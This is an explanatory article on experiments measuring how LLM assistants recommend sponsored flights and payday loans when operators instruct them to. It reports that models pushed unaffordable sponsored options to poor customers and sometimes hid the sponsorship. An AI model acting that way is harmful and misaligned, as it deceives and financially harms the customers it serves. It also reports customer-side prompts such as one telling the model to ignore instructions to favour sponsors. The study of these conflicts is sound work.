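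In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) stated the customer's wealth directly to separate it from the customer's circumstances. They also varied the commission the site would earn on a sponsored ticket. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight in 100 trials of each combination of wealth and commission.

| Commission | $500 in wealth | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
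|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The customer's wealth made a difference of almost 80 percentage points, while the commission made hardly any. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Wu and colleagues also found that models responded less consistently to the commission than to the customer's finances. So the models favoured sponsors because the operator had asked them to, without working out how much the operator would earn. An operator may gain little by telling its assistant about a higher commission.

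Customers in the $500 column could not afford the sponsored flight, yet the model recommended it to them in 10% to 15% of trials. In Wu and colleagues' own test with customers who could afford only the cheaper ticket, the average across models was 21%.

### How far to trust the percentages

Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten newer or different models with freely available weights, and found the same main result. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. All ten did so more often for well-off customers, though with 100 trials per model, only three of the gaps were statistically significant.

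The exact rates depend on which judge classifies the replies. Both teams used another AI model for this, and on the same 1,000 replies the share classified as recommending the sponsor was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The share classified as hiding the sponsorship varied even more, at 5%, 33% and 34%. Wu and colleagues' average of 65% covers a narrower set of replies, but it relies on the same kind of judgment and should be read with a wide margin of error.

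The payday loan test has a different weakness. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promoting payday lenders if it contained certain words, including "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count too. They read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few for that estimate, because even if none of them had been a warning, the true share of warnings could be as high as 10%. But the measured rate was 96% for the ten models and 100% for the two from OpenAI, so miscounting that much would not change the conclusion.

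### What a customer can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding one sentence to their request.

| Added to the request | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Be my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
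| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence that worked best also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well. The experiment therefore mainly shows that models follow a clear criterion when the customer states one. Stating one is easy for a flight, which customers can choose by price. It is harder for a laptop or an insurance policy, where customers ask for advice because they don't know which criteria matter.

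The trick also works only if the cheaper flight is among the options available to the model. A real assistant may search for flights itself, and the operator decides what it can search. If it can search only sponsors' flights, even a neutral table will list only those. The customer also has to suspect a problem first, which is less likely when the assistant doesn't mention its sponsors.

Maier and colleagues expect independent price-comparison services to limit the damage, as they did when airfares became hard to compare. They concede that this won't help someone who needs money today and takes the first loan the assistant suggests. The model or the company that runs it has to protect that customer.

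### Sponsored agents and purchases inside the chat

ChatGPT may soon contain assistants that work more like the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* describes an option for advertisers to buy conversations with such an agent. OpenAI had said in its January announcement that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly.

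An airline's agent that recommends the airline's own flights breaks no promise if people know whose agent it is, because its interest is then obvious. The label therefore matters more here than it does for an ad below an answer. The label's wording made a difference even in Edelman and Gilchrist's search experiment, where the ads at least looked like links. Someone who moves from ChatGPT's answer to a sponsor's agent may stay in the same window and get replies in the same style. A fair test would ask users a few minutes later whether ChatGPT or the sponsor's agent had given them a particular piece of advice.

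Commissions tie the operator's income to the assistant's advice more directly than advertising does. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that logged-in users have been able to buy from sellers including Etsy, Shopify and Walmart within ChatGPT since September 2025. If an assistant's operator takes a share of such sales, its conflicts of interest depend on the terms. If the rate varies by seller, the operator gains by favouring the sellers who pay most. A single rate removes that incentive but still rewards recommending expensive products. At 3%, the $1,350 flight in Wu and colleagues' experiment would earn the operator $40.50 and the $600 flight $18. With a flat fee per order, the operator would earn the same from either flight, but still nothing if the assistant advised the customer not to travel.
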